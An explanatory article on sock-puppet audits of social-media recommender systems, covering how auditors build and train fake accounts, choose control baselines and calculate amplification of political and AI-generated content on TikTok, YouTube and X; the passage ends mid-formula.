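# Sock-Puppet Audits of Recommender Systems and the Measurement of AI Content Amplification

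## What is a sock-puppet audit?

A sock-puppet audit tests the software that chooses what people see on social media. Researchers create accounts that imitate ordinary users, control how each one behaves, and record what the platform shows it. Suppose two accounts are identical except that one has watched forty political videos. If their feeds then become different and stay different, the platform is probably responding to those videos. The name comes from internet slang, in which a sock puppet is a false online identity.

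Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran a fairly typical audit. Their software logged in to YouTube accounts and had each one watch 40 videos on a single topic, such as the American political right, for up to 30 minutes a video. This raised the topic's share of the recommendations on the account's homepage, though never above half. The software then used each account to test one method of removing the topic, repeating it many times, while control accounts only refreshed the page. Clicking "Not interested" worked best and removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. The researchers could measure these effects without access to YouTube's code, but they could not say why the button works on the homepage and hardly at all beside a playing video.

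### How a recommender system chooses

A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos a platform shows each user. According to TikTok, the system behind its For You feed starts by gathering a large pool of videos that have passed moderation. For each video, it estimates how likely the user is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip it, and combines these estimates into one score. It fills the feed with the highest-scoring videos after replacing any that are too similar to their neighbours and applying fixed rules, such as one that ensures the feed includes creators from the user's region.

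The combining step matters more than it may seem to. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

where each P is an estimated probability and each w is a weight that the company sets. Weights that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. Take a post that a user has a 10% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. The like adds 0.10 to the score and the reply adds 0.27, so the unlikely reply counts for more than the likely like. A feed built this way can favour posts that start arguments without anyone at the company having decided to promote arguments.

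The estimates are based on signals, which are anything the platform records about the user, the item or the setting. TikTok (2023) gives heavy weight to a user finishing a longer video and light weight to the viewer and creator being in the same country. YouTube relies mainly on watch history for its homepage and on the current video for suggesting what to play next, and also uses searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and satisfaction surveys. It tells users that it also considers location, language and time of day.

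These are the companies' own descriptions, and outside researchers who tested TikTok's disagree about which signals matter most. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, found that following a creator changed the feed most, then watching a video for longer, then liking it. Mosnar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ranked watching first and following second. Their evidence on likes is weak because their accounts browsed through TikTok's website, and they suspected that the system ignores likes made there. Both studies found that watching a video affects the feed, which complicates audits because an account cannot look at a feed for long without changing it.

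A fresh account is the nearest thing an auditor has to a clean start, because it has no history on the platform. TikTok invites new users to pick categories such as pets or travel, and shows those who decline a general feed of popular videos. Their first likes, comments and replays then start the personalisation, which means that recommendations change based on information the platform holds or infers about the account. YouTube's homepage shows no recommendations to users who have switched watch history off and have little past history. But even a fresh account gives the platform its country, language and device, and Boeker and Urman found that both language and location altered what TikTok recommended.

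### Why outsiders work from the outside

Companies guard recommender systems as trade secrets, so independent auditors usually have only black-box access. They can give the system inputs and see its outputs, but not its code, data or internal workings. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that personalisation makes this much harder than auditing a spam filter, which can be tested with a fixed set of messages. A feed depends on everything the account has done so far, which depends in turn on what the feed offered earlier, so nobody can try every possible history.

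X is the one large platform that has published much of its recommender code, and its releases show the limits of auditing from code alone. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version, about 615,000 lines, backwards from the timeline that users see. They found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The missing components included much of what determines which posts X filters out and how it ranks the rest. In January 2026, X published newer code in which a large language model similar to its chatbot Grok does the ranking. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) noted that X had left out the trained model and its training data. This time X also withheld the weights, citing security.

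So auditors mostly resort to observing a system's behaviour. According to Bekavac and Mayer, such methods can show how a system behaves but not why.

### From housing testers to fake accounts

The method is older than internet platforms. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began using pairs of testers to detect racial discrimination. They sent two equally qualified people, one white and one Black, to the same housing agent and compared how the agent treated them. Turner and James, in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, describe nearly four decades of such studies sponsored by the department, and Oh and Yinger, in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, review four nationwide ones. Hiring researchers similarly mailed employers matched résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, such as Emily or Lakisha, and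 counted the replies.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying this design to online platforms. They noted that two live testers always differ in more than race, and that a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. A fake account is closer to the résumé, since a researcher can copy it and change one detail. But an employer reads a résumé once, whereas a feed keeps changing in response to everything the account does. Housing studies also measured how common discrimination was across many landlords, with little interest in any one of them. An audit of YouTube examines a single named company, which has reasons to resist.

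Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five designs, which differ mainly in what the auditor can control.

| Type of audit | What the auditor does | What the auditor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the platform's source code | Which parts of the program to examine, but not the data that shape its behaviour |
| Survey of users | Asks real users what they saw, or collects their records | Who takes part, but not what they do |
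| Scraping | Sends the platform repeated requests and saves the results | The requests, with no attempt to act like a user |
| Sock puppet | Runs fake accounts with software | Each account's profile and behaviour |
| Crowdsourced | Pays or recruits people to carry out set tasks | The tasks, but not everything else about the people |

Only sock puppets and crowdsourced testers let the auditor assign conditions, ideally at random, and then attribute differences in results to those conditions. A survey might find that poorer users get worse search results, but income is correlated with location, device and habits, and a survey cannot easily separate their effects. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code audits would reveal much, because bad behaviour can arise from the code and its data together. They cited Reddit, which had published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers then disagreed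 publicly about what the code did. X's later code releases have supported these doubts about code audits.

Their forecast about sock puppets has proved less accurate. They expected US computer-fraud law to make fake accounts unworkable in many important cases, and recommended crowdsourcing instead. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. Plain scraping was the most common method, used in 87 papers. Another 48 collected results while imitating a particular kind of user, which usually means sock puppets. Only 32 used crowdsourcing, and one audited the code of open-source news apps. Researchers seem to have given more weight to control and cost than to legal risk. Morosini and colleagues warn, however, that scripted accounts are less realistic because their behavior varies less than people's.

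### Who runs these audits

University researchers produce most of the published work. Urman and colleagues reviewed 176 papers and counted fewer than five audits of all types a year before 2017 and more than 30 a year in 2023 and 2024. Google Search appears in 67 of the papers, YouTube in 31 and TikTok in only five, and more than half include the United States. The review searched academic literature in English, so it misses whatever other organisations published on their own.

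Some of that other work is well known. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave YouTube users a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button and tracked what the platform suggested afterwards. *The Wall Street Journal* investigated TikTok's feed, and Boeker and Urman later tested its conclusions but could not confirm them. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, reviewed the auditing techniques that a regulator could use to inspect a platform. *The DSA's Blind Spot (2026)* argues for outside audits as a check on the compliance reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from the largest platforms.

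Companies also audit themselves, but the review found only three published examples, from Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn. More would be useful, because only a company can randomly give real users different versions of its feed, as Twitter did when it compared its algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Morosini and colleagues regard such experiments as the strongest evidence available on cause and effect, but the company decides whether to run them.

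### Why AI-generated content became a target

AI-generated content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or mainly by a generative model. It had circulated on social media for years, but in 2025 video became cheap and easy to make. Google built its Veo 3 video generator into YouTube Shorts, and OpenAI released Sora 2, since discontinued, whose realistic clips spread across other platforms. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, link the surge in this content to money. TikTok, for instance, pays creators according to views, so someone who can produce hundreds of clips a day needs only a few to become popular. One minute-long AI-generated video, about a cat whose partner leaves him for a rich cat, drew 186.5 million views.

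YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named managing "AI slop" as a priority for 2026, while a Facebook vice president said the company treats such content like any other. When a platform ranks cheap synthetic video by the same engagement estimates as everything else, its recommender determines how much of that video people see. Auditors want to know whether the recommender amplifies this material, meaning whether it shows more of it than a stated baseline would.

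Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments, written between January 2023 and October 2025, that used the phrase "AI slop". Many posters blamed the platforms for forcing the material on them, and some said they had clicked "Not interested" hundreds of times to no effect. This seems to conflict with the 88% reduction that Liu and colleagues measured, but their experiment dates from 2022 and concerned political and antitheist channels. People for whom the button works also have little reason to complain on Reddit. The complaints therefore can't show how well the button works on AI slop, but a controlled test might.

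Such a test needs a definition of "AI slop", and there is no agreed one. The Cambridge Dictionary, which added the new sense in June 2025, defines slop as "content on the internet that is of very low quality", especially when AI made it. Li and Banks propose "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". Their "constitutional defects" are faults in the item itself, such as melted faces, incoherent plots, cruelty or false claims, and the fact that no human made it. "Platform logics" are the payment schemes and ranking rules that reward mass production.

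The two definitions can classify the same video differently. A lazy compilation that a person edited by hand could be slop for Cambridge, where AI is only the typical source, but not for Li and Banks, who require it. A competent AI image could be slop for Li and Banks but not for Cambridge. Some Reddit posters rejected a picture because it was AI-generated, even though they agreed with its message about accepting trans children. Others defended clips they enjoyed as too good to be called slop, and one praised a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop", which is close to a contradiction under the dictionary's wording. Li and Banks drew their sample from people who already use the term, and a single researcher did the initial coding, so the study is better evidence that these usages exist than of how common each one is.

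Platforms' own labels don't resolve the dispute. TikTok, YouTube and Meta all mark some AI-generated content, but they require disclosure mainly when a clip looks real enough to deceive, so the cartoon cats can go unlabeled. The definition from Li and Banks is also hard to apply to a recorded feed, because it depends on how an audience reacts and a fake account has no reactions of its own. An auditor has to identify slop by some rule about the video itself instead, and the measured share of slop in the feed will depend on that rule.

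## How is an audit run, step by step?

After choosing a rule for recognising the content, an auditor has to create accounts, give them a history and find something to compare their feeds with. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) went through all of these stages in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* to find out how quickly TikTok's For You feed picks up a user's interest and how much of the feed then matches that interest.

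The researchers first tried a wider range of topics, then settled on gaming and food because TikTok has plenty of videos about both. A puppet can only react to videos it comes across, so an account with a rare interest might scroll for a long time without giving the platform any signal.

### Creating and training the accounts

Baumann and colleagues created 42 accounts: 14 interested in gaming, 14 in food and 14 in both. They ran the accounts in seven rounds between June and August 2024, with two of each type per round. All 42 browsed as English-speaking men in the United States, so country and language could not explain any differences between their feeds. The accounts watched roughly 500 videos a day, and most ran for about a week.

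Auditors also have to keep the accounts from affecting each other's results. Each one had its own name, email address and browser profile, so cookies from one account could not affect what TikTok showed another. An account's earlier activity can also affect its own later results. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. Google returned the chain's Boston shop along with results about its shops in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they left 11 minutes between searches. Waiting doesn't solve the problem on TikTok, where the feed is designed to use an account's past activity, so auditors usually start each test with new accounts.

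Training an account means giving it a history that shows interest in a topic. For each video, Baumann and colleagues' software sent the description and hashtags to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to classify whether the video was about the account's topic. If the model returned "True", the software liked the video, replayed it one to three times and followed its creator. If the model returned "False", the software skipped to the next video after playing 5–10% of the current one.

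These accounts trained on the feed itself, which let the researchers see when TikTok detected their interests. Other teams train first and measure afterwards. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, had most of their 68 accounts search for an assigned subject and watch 25 matching videos. They waited a day for TikTok to process this history, then had the accounts browse the For You feed for up to an hour a day, for as long as 15 days. That design is better for studying what TikTok does with an interest it has already detected, but it can't show how long detection took.

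### From a feed to a number

Baumann and colleagues' software saved the description, hashtags, length, creator and like count of each video it encountered. The accounts watched 128,148 videos, about half of them duplicates. Before the analysis, the researchers dropped the 12% that lacked a description or hashtags.

Baumann and colleagues did not need a separate labelling stage, because a "True" from the model both made the account like a video and counted that video as a match in the results. This saves work, but a single error then affects both the account's behaviour and the results. Suppose the model mistakes a video about a cooking game for food content. The account likes it, TikTok may send more of the same, and the analysis counts those videos as food too. Pecher and colleagues tested their model on 350 videos that they had labelled by hand, and Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026),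 in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, compared theirs with four human raters. Baumann and colleagues report no such check.

Once the videos are labeled, each feed becomes a sequence of ones and zeros, where S(t) = 1 if the t-th video matches the account's interest and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging S over a moving window gives the rate of matching videos at each point. For example, if 30 of the surrounding 50 videos match, the rate is 60%. The researchers then used change-point detection, a statistical method that finds where the average of a sequence shifts, to identify when TikTok began recommending more of the topic.

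| Account's interest | Average videos before the increase began | Share of matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% |

The matching share usually began to rise steeply within the first 200 videos, which Baumann and colleagues equate to about an hour and a half of browsing. Around the start of the increase, it rose by about 0.9 percentage points with each video for the gaming accounts and 0.5 for the food accounts.

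The overall shares are reported with decimals, but they aren't that precise. Adding up the account-by-account figures in the preprint's supplement gives about 75% for gaming and 64% for food, well above the headline numbers, and the researchers don't explain the gap. Some of their charts also show 12 accounts per group, while the supplement has 14. Both versions support the claim that TikTok learned the interests quickly and filled much of the feed with matching videos. A comparison that depends on a few percentage points would be less reliable.

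They are also cautious about why gaming did better than food. Users might engage more with gaming, TikTok might have more of it to recommend, or it might be easier to classify. The preprint's abstract treated the difference as a sign of "topic-specific biases". The abstract of the journal version, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), kept the finding that intensity varies but dropped that phrase.

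In the saved records, accounts that received more videos matching their interest encountered fewer new hashtags, with a correlation of −0.92 among the gaming accounts. Some of this is nearly automatic, since gaming videos tend to share hashtags, but the feed did narrow as matching videos took up more of it. About a third of what the gaming accounts saw was still about something else.

Detailed records also help auditors work out why a later audit got a different result. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that an account drawn to sad videos was seeing 93% depression-related content after 224 videos. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, tried to repeat this and found little or no personalisation. The newspaper had not published exactly which experiments it ran or their full results. Aarne thought TikTok had most likely changed its system in the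 meantime, but without the original data nobody could rule out a difference in method.

### What would the accounts have seen anyway?

Kaplan and colleagues ran an untrained account alongside each trained one, because a feed full of cooking videos may only reflect how common they are on TikTok. Across 200 videos, the account trained on cooking received 89 cooking videos and the untrained one received 17. Without the untrained account, an auditor might attribute all 89 to personalisation. For sports betting, the trained account also received 89 videos on the topic, but the untrained one received only three, so personalisation had a larger effect.

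The two accounts have to run at the same time because a trend can take off overnight and the company can change its software between sessions. In Baumann and colleagues' supplement, gaming accounts that started in June got 53–66% gaming videos, while those that started in July or August with the same instructions got 76–92%. Something had changed, either at TikTok or in how the accounts ran. Testing gaming in July and food in June would therefore have mixed differences between the months with differences between the topics. Running both topics in every round avoided this.

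Giving accounts the same viewing history allows an even tighter comparison. Kaplan and colleagues copied the viewing history of one trained account onto new ones, and the feeds of four copies were statistically indistinguishable from the original's. This let them start several accounts from the same point and change only what each did next. In one such test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested".

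However, even perfectly matched accounts get different feeds. Recommenders mix in unfamiliar videos on purpose, and companies often test variations on only some users. Boeker and Urman ran pairs of identical accounts that only scrolled, and on average 66–70% of the posts differed between the two feeds. An auditor who didn't know this might find a 70% difference between a trained account and its control and wrongly report a strong effect.

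Hannák and colleagues dealt with this by adding one extra account to every experiment. To test whether gender affected Google's results, they created a male account, a female account, one with the gender "other", and a second female account identical to the first. All four ran the same searches at the same time. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, meaning variation unrelated to the thing under test. The auditor subtracts it:

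effect = D(test, control) − D(control, duplicate)

where D is the share of results that differ between two accounts. Suppose a trained TikTok account and its control differ in 80% of their posts, while an identical pair differs in 68%. Only the remaining 12 percentage points are evidence of personalisation. Applying this logic to 200 real Google users, Hannák and colleagues attributed 11.7% of results to personalisation. When they tested the possible causes one at a time on artificial accounts, only being logged in and the location of the user's internet address had an effect above the noise. Gender did not.

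A single identical pair may also misrepresent the noise. On 7 July 2024, Baumann and colleagues started two accounts with the same interest in both gaming and food. Over the following week, one received 91% gaming and 2% food, while the other received 26% gaming and 60% food. Small early differences probably grew, because each like affected what TikTok offered next. Mosnar and colleagues found that hashtag overlap between the feeds of identically configured accounts ranged from 2% to 28%. Auditors therefore need several pairs to learn how much the noise varies.

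Baumann and colleagues tried to run accounts with no interests, the most obvious control, but TikTok's bot detection removed them. As substitutes, they used the rate of matching videos before the increase began, and the amount of gaming content that food accounts saw and vice versa. By the second measure, gaming averaged only about 3% of a food account's feed. A neutral user would probably see more, since food had already taken up more than half of the feed. The gap between 3% and 67% is too large for this to overturn the main finding, but an exact estimate of how much TikTok multiplied gaming content would depend heavily on the missing accounts.

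Baumann and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only two topics, in one country, for about a week each. They judged videos by their text alone, which would be a serious weakness in an audit of AI-generated video whose captions don't mention AI. Their accounts liked, replayed and followed every time a video matched, which no real person does.

### Three ways of driving a puppet

How lifelike a puppet is depends on how its next action is chosen. The oldest approach is a fixed script of rules that the researcher writes in advance. Boeker and Urman's accounts, for example, liked any video with a hashtag from a list that included "football", "minecraft" and "puppy". *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) used 20 accounts that loaded videos at intervals of 10–20 seconds and searched for set keywords, collecting more than 7,000 videos in four days.

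Scripts give the auditor the most control, because two accounts with the same script respond to the same video in the same way. They take little effort to run but can take a lot to build. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months reproducing earlier scripted audits, partly because TikTok kept changing its web pages. TikTok also banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. Scripted behaviour is also crude. For example, a script that looks for hashtags will ignore a football video that has none, and the account will seem uninterested in football.

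A person can run the account instead. *WhichTok* (2026) describes researchers who created an account for a fictional 14-year-old girl and used it to search for hashtags about teenage pregnancy. This takes no programming skill, and a person can understand a joke or an image that a list of hashtags would miss. But it is slow. Baumann and colleagues' videos averaged 79 seconds and their accounts watched about 64% of each, so a person would have needed roughly 1,800 hours to watch the same amount, which is most of a working year. People also can't keep their behaviour constant. Someone may watch a shocking video for a few extra seconds without noticing, which changes the account's history. Manual scrolling is therefore a poor way to measure small differences between accounts, though it works well for finding out what a platform contains.

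Language models offer a compromise, and auditors use them in two ways. Baumann and colleagues used a model only to decide whether a video was on topic, and a fixed rule determined how the account responded. Pecher and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4.1, in much the same role but also gave it a transcript of each video's soundtrack, which improved its judgements of topic by about 2% and of political or scientific stance by about 6%. In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues left more of the decision to the model. They gave it a written persona, with an age, a home city and political views, and let it choose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

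An account driven by a persona can react to content that nobody anticipated, and the auditor can give the same persona to dozens of accounts while changing only the age or gender that the platform sees. The audit in *The DSA's Blind Spot* needed machines with graphics processors to analyse TikTok videos in real time, and people to monitor the accounts throughout. The paper cites these demands as a reason for limiting the audit to four topics, one location and ten days of main data collection.

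It is harder to say whether a persona behaves like the person it describes. Morosini and colleagues argue that the model's quirks cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That is reasonable for measuring how X responds to a user's stated age, but not for measuring what a conservative retiree sees on X, because a real retiree might like quite different posts and so get a different feed. The behaviour is also partly scripted, since their instructions pushed the model to act on at least one post in five rather than ignore it.

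## What counts as amplification, and how is it calculated?

People often confuse three claims that a recorded feed can support, about prevalence, personalisation and amplification. Prevalence is the share of items shown that are of a given kind. An auditor can calculate it from a single feed, but needs a control account to measure personalisation and a baseline to measure amplification.

In the cooking test that Kaplan and colleagues ran on TikTok, the share of cooking videos in the trained account's feed measures prevalence, and the amount by which it exceeds the untrained account's share measures personalisation. Neither shows whether TikTok amplifies cooking, because TikTok's algorithm also chose the untrained account's videos. Cooking videos may make up a much larger or smaller share of what the algorithm shows everyone than of what people upload.

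A platform that pushed its owner's posts equally into every feed would be amplifying them without personalisation. Personalisation can also leave a topic's overall exposure unchanged, for example if a platform showed keen cooks extra cooking videos and removed the same number from everyone else's feeds. Some figures about AI slop, such as the video-editing company Kapwing's counts of AI-made clips in a new YouTube account's feed, measure only prevalence.

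To claim amplification, an auditor has to choose a baseline. Suppose AI videos make up 10% of uploads to a platform, 20% of a chronological feed and 30% of the algorithmic feed. Amplification is 30 / 10 = 3.0 times relative to uploads and 30 / 20 = 1.5 times relative to the chronological feed. Both figures are correct. People follow accounts that post more AI videos than average, which doubles the share before any ranking happens, and the algorithm then multiplies it by 1.5.

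There is no agreed baseline for measuring amplification. The philosopher Seth Lazar writes in *Lecture II* (2024) that amplification is hard to define because it presupposes a baseline, and it isn't obvious what the baseline should be. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* notes that people also disagree about which of a platform's many systems count as "the algorithm".

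### The ratio from Twitter's own experiment

The usual measure comes from inside a platform. When Twitter began ranking its home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For a set of tweets T, such as everything a party's legislators posted, they calculated each day:

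amplification of T = ((ranked-feed users who saw any of T + 1) / (4 × control users who saw any of T + 4) − 1) × 100%

The factor of 4 corrects for the groups' different sizes, and the small additions prevent division by zero. A result of 0% means that the tweets reached the same proportion of both groups, and 100% means that ranking doubled their reach.

Huszár and colleagues applied this to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. In six of the seven, Twitter amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The difference was not significant in Germany. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

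However, when the researchers calculated the ratio for each politician separately, they found no significant link between party and amplification. The individual and group results can differ because the group figure counts each user once, however many of the party's politicians that user sees. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 different people on the chronological feed, and ranking shows both politicians to the same 200 people. Each politician's reach has doubled, but the party still reaches 200 people, so its group amplification is 0%. "Twitter amplifies the right" therefore describes the combined audience of parties and may not hold for a typical right-wing politician.

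Because the ratio is based on people rather than posts, every party can gain at once, as nearly all of them did here. Shares of a feed can't all rise together, since a larger share for one kind of post leaves less room for others. So it makes no sense to compare Huszár's 176% with a percentage from an audit that measured shares.

The experiment also had no clean control group, because users on the chronological feed still saw tweets that their friends had found through the ranked one and passed on. Huszár and colleagues expected this to shrink the differences, which would make their figures underestimates. Twitter had been using the same experiment to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over the years.

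Outsiders can partly measure amplification by collecting the ranked and chronological feeds of the same person. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) defined an account's amplification as the number of its tweets in users' ranked timelines minus the number in their chronological ones. Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, had the highest amplification by a wide margin.

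*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data from 806 American users. Right-leaning accounts again gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for verification status, posting style and whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility whatever their politics. A group's amplification figure doesn't show whether the algorithm favours the group itself or the way its members post.

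### What other baselines measure

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one can understate amplification, even if both are recorded perfectly, because the algorithm may already have influenced which accounts the user follows. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to keep to one feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts it had led them to, so their chronological feeds still reflected some of its earlier influence.

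A more general problem is that comparing two rankings of the same content can mislead substantially, as the statistician Dean Eckles argued in 2021 (quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*). People post partly in response to what the ranking rewards, so without that ranking there would be different content to rank. The comparison is also of little use for a new puppet that follows nobody, because its chronological feed is empty.

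Article 38 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them, to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) interprets the requirement roughly as a recommender without personalisation. Auditors can compare this version with the profiled feed to measure the effect of the platform's profile of the user, but not the effect of ranking. The platform may still order the non-profiled feed by popularity, and if popular AI slop fills both feeds, the comparison will show no amplification of it.

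Users have also had trouble keeping the option switched on. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in October 2025. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users still lacked them in mid-March. The appeal court upheld the ruling that month, and Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only Dutch users, so an auditor elsewhere in the EU should check the setting throughout each session. If the baseline account returns to the profiled feed unnoticed, the two feeds will look alike and the measured effect will shrink towards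 zero.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, has filed a complaint that YouTube's non-profiled option is also hard to find. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that official compliance audits test user control in varying ways and that the reports on Facebook and Instagram are nearly identical, so the audits are a poor substitute for checking the platforms directly. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data-protection authorities, has advised platforms to present both options equally and to limit data collection while the non-profiled one is active. If platforms followed that advice, a puppet could browse the baseline feed without giving the algorithm much data about itself.

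**A control account.** Some auditors use control accounts as the baseline for amplification too. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara used a version of this in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the US election. Their baseline was a set of puppets with politically balanced feeds. For each author on X, they calculated:

a = ((E_left + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%

E_left is the average number of times the author appears per 1,000 tweets shown to the left-leaning puppets, and E_balanced is the same figure for the balanced puppets. The researchers did the same calculation for right-leaning puppets. They called the result an amplification ratio, but it measures personalisation. If X showed an author's tweets 50 times per 1,000 to every account, the ratio would be 0%, however unusual that level of promotion was.

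Measuring amplification against **the share among all uploads** includes the effects of everything between upload and viewing, including moderation, ranking and creators' existing audiences. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses a similar baseline for music. An amplification of 1 means that the system recommends a song in proportion to how often it appears in the training data, and a higher value means that it recommends the song more than that.

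Outsiders rarely know what share of a video platform's uploads is AI-generated, and that share can change without affecting anyone's feed. If one spammer uploaded a million AI clips that nobody ever saw, the AI share of uploads would rise and the measured amplification of AI content would fall. This is a concern for studies of AI slop because mass uploading is part of how the slop business works.

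Amplification can be measured against **what the user would have chosen alone**. This is probably the comparison most people have in mind when they blame an algorithm, and it is the hardest to make. *Making Amplification Measurable*, published by Tech Policy Press, lists separating the algorithm from human behaviour as one of five requirements for a useful measure, and one of the two hard ones. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) counts a topic as amplified only if people systematically consume it despite getting little value from it. The paper aims to explain why audits that blindly follow recommendations arrive at extreme content, while studies of real users find that recommenders aren't its main driver. In its model, users mostly decline niche content, and the recommender then shows them less of it.

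An auditor could instead use a person's past choices as the baseline, or pair a bot that copies a real user with one that only follows recommendations. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) took the first approach, comparing how often several recommenders suggested items with content warnings, such as those for blood and gore, with how often such items appeared in each user's history. By this measure, random selection amplified these items most on one of its datasets, while personalised systems showed them less often than they appeared in users' histories. A person's history also reflects what earlier algorithms offered, as Gauthier and colleagues' experiment suggests.

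### Fourteen personas on X

Morosini and colleagues adapted Huszár's ratio so outsiders could use it. They also wanted to know whether X responds to a user's apparent age, gender and location when the user's behaviour stays the same.

The researchers wrote 14 personas, taking demographic details from US Census data and political views from the Pew Research Center's classification of American voters. They planned to run 80 accounts per persona, or 1,120 in all, from election day on 5 November 2024 until 28 November. X's verification checks stopped some accounts at sign-up, and 826 ran successfully, according to an appendix to the paper. Each account was meant to browse for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half in the algorithmic For You feed and half in the chronological Following feed. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose how each account responded to each post, based on its persona. The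 accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures.

For each type of post, the researchers calculated:

A = (rate in For You / rate in Following − 1) × 100%

A rate is the share of posts that are of a given type. Each account's rate is the average of its daily rates, and the overall rate is the average across accounts, so accounts that ran longer did not count for more. The For You shares in the table below are calculated from the other figures.

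| Type of post | Share of Following | Share of For You | Amplification, all accounts (95% interval) | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% (9.1 to 19.8) | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% (15.8 to 31.9) | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (−14.6 to 2.1) | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% (14.4 to 69.7) | +80.3% | −4.0% |
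| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% (23.7 to 41.6) | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| From widely followed authors | 64.5% | 66.7% | +3.4% (−6.1 to 16.7) | −11.0% | +38.4% |

X amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left- and right-leaning accounts, so the algorithm doesn't seem to be giving people what they agree with. Toxic posts rose sharply for left-leaning accounts but not detectably for right-leaning ones. The researchers did not test why, though a persona that reads the replies to posts it dislikes might lead X to show it more of those posts.

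Toxic posts also had the highest ratio overall, but they started from a low base. Out of every 100 posts, the For You feed contained about 1.5 more toxic ones than the Following feed and 5.4 more political ones. So Morosini and colleagues also used a second measure, the additive lift:

lift = rate in For You − rate in Following

They calculated this for each account on each day. A ratio would often be undefined at that scale, because on many days an account saw no toxic posts in its Following feed, so the denominator would be zero.

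The lift was the outcome in their test of age, gender and location. In ordinary data these are hard to separate from behaviour, since a 65-year-old and a 25-year-old probably like different posts. The quantity they set out to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, holds behaviour fixed:

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

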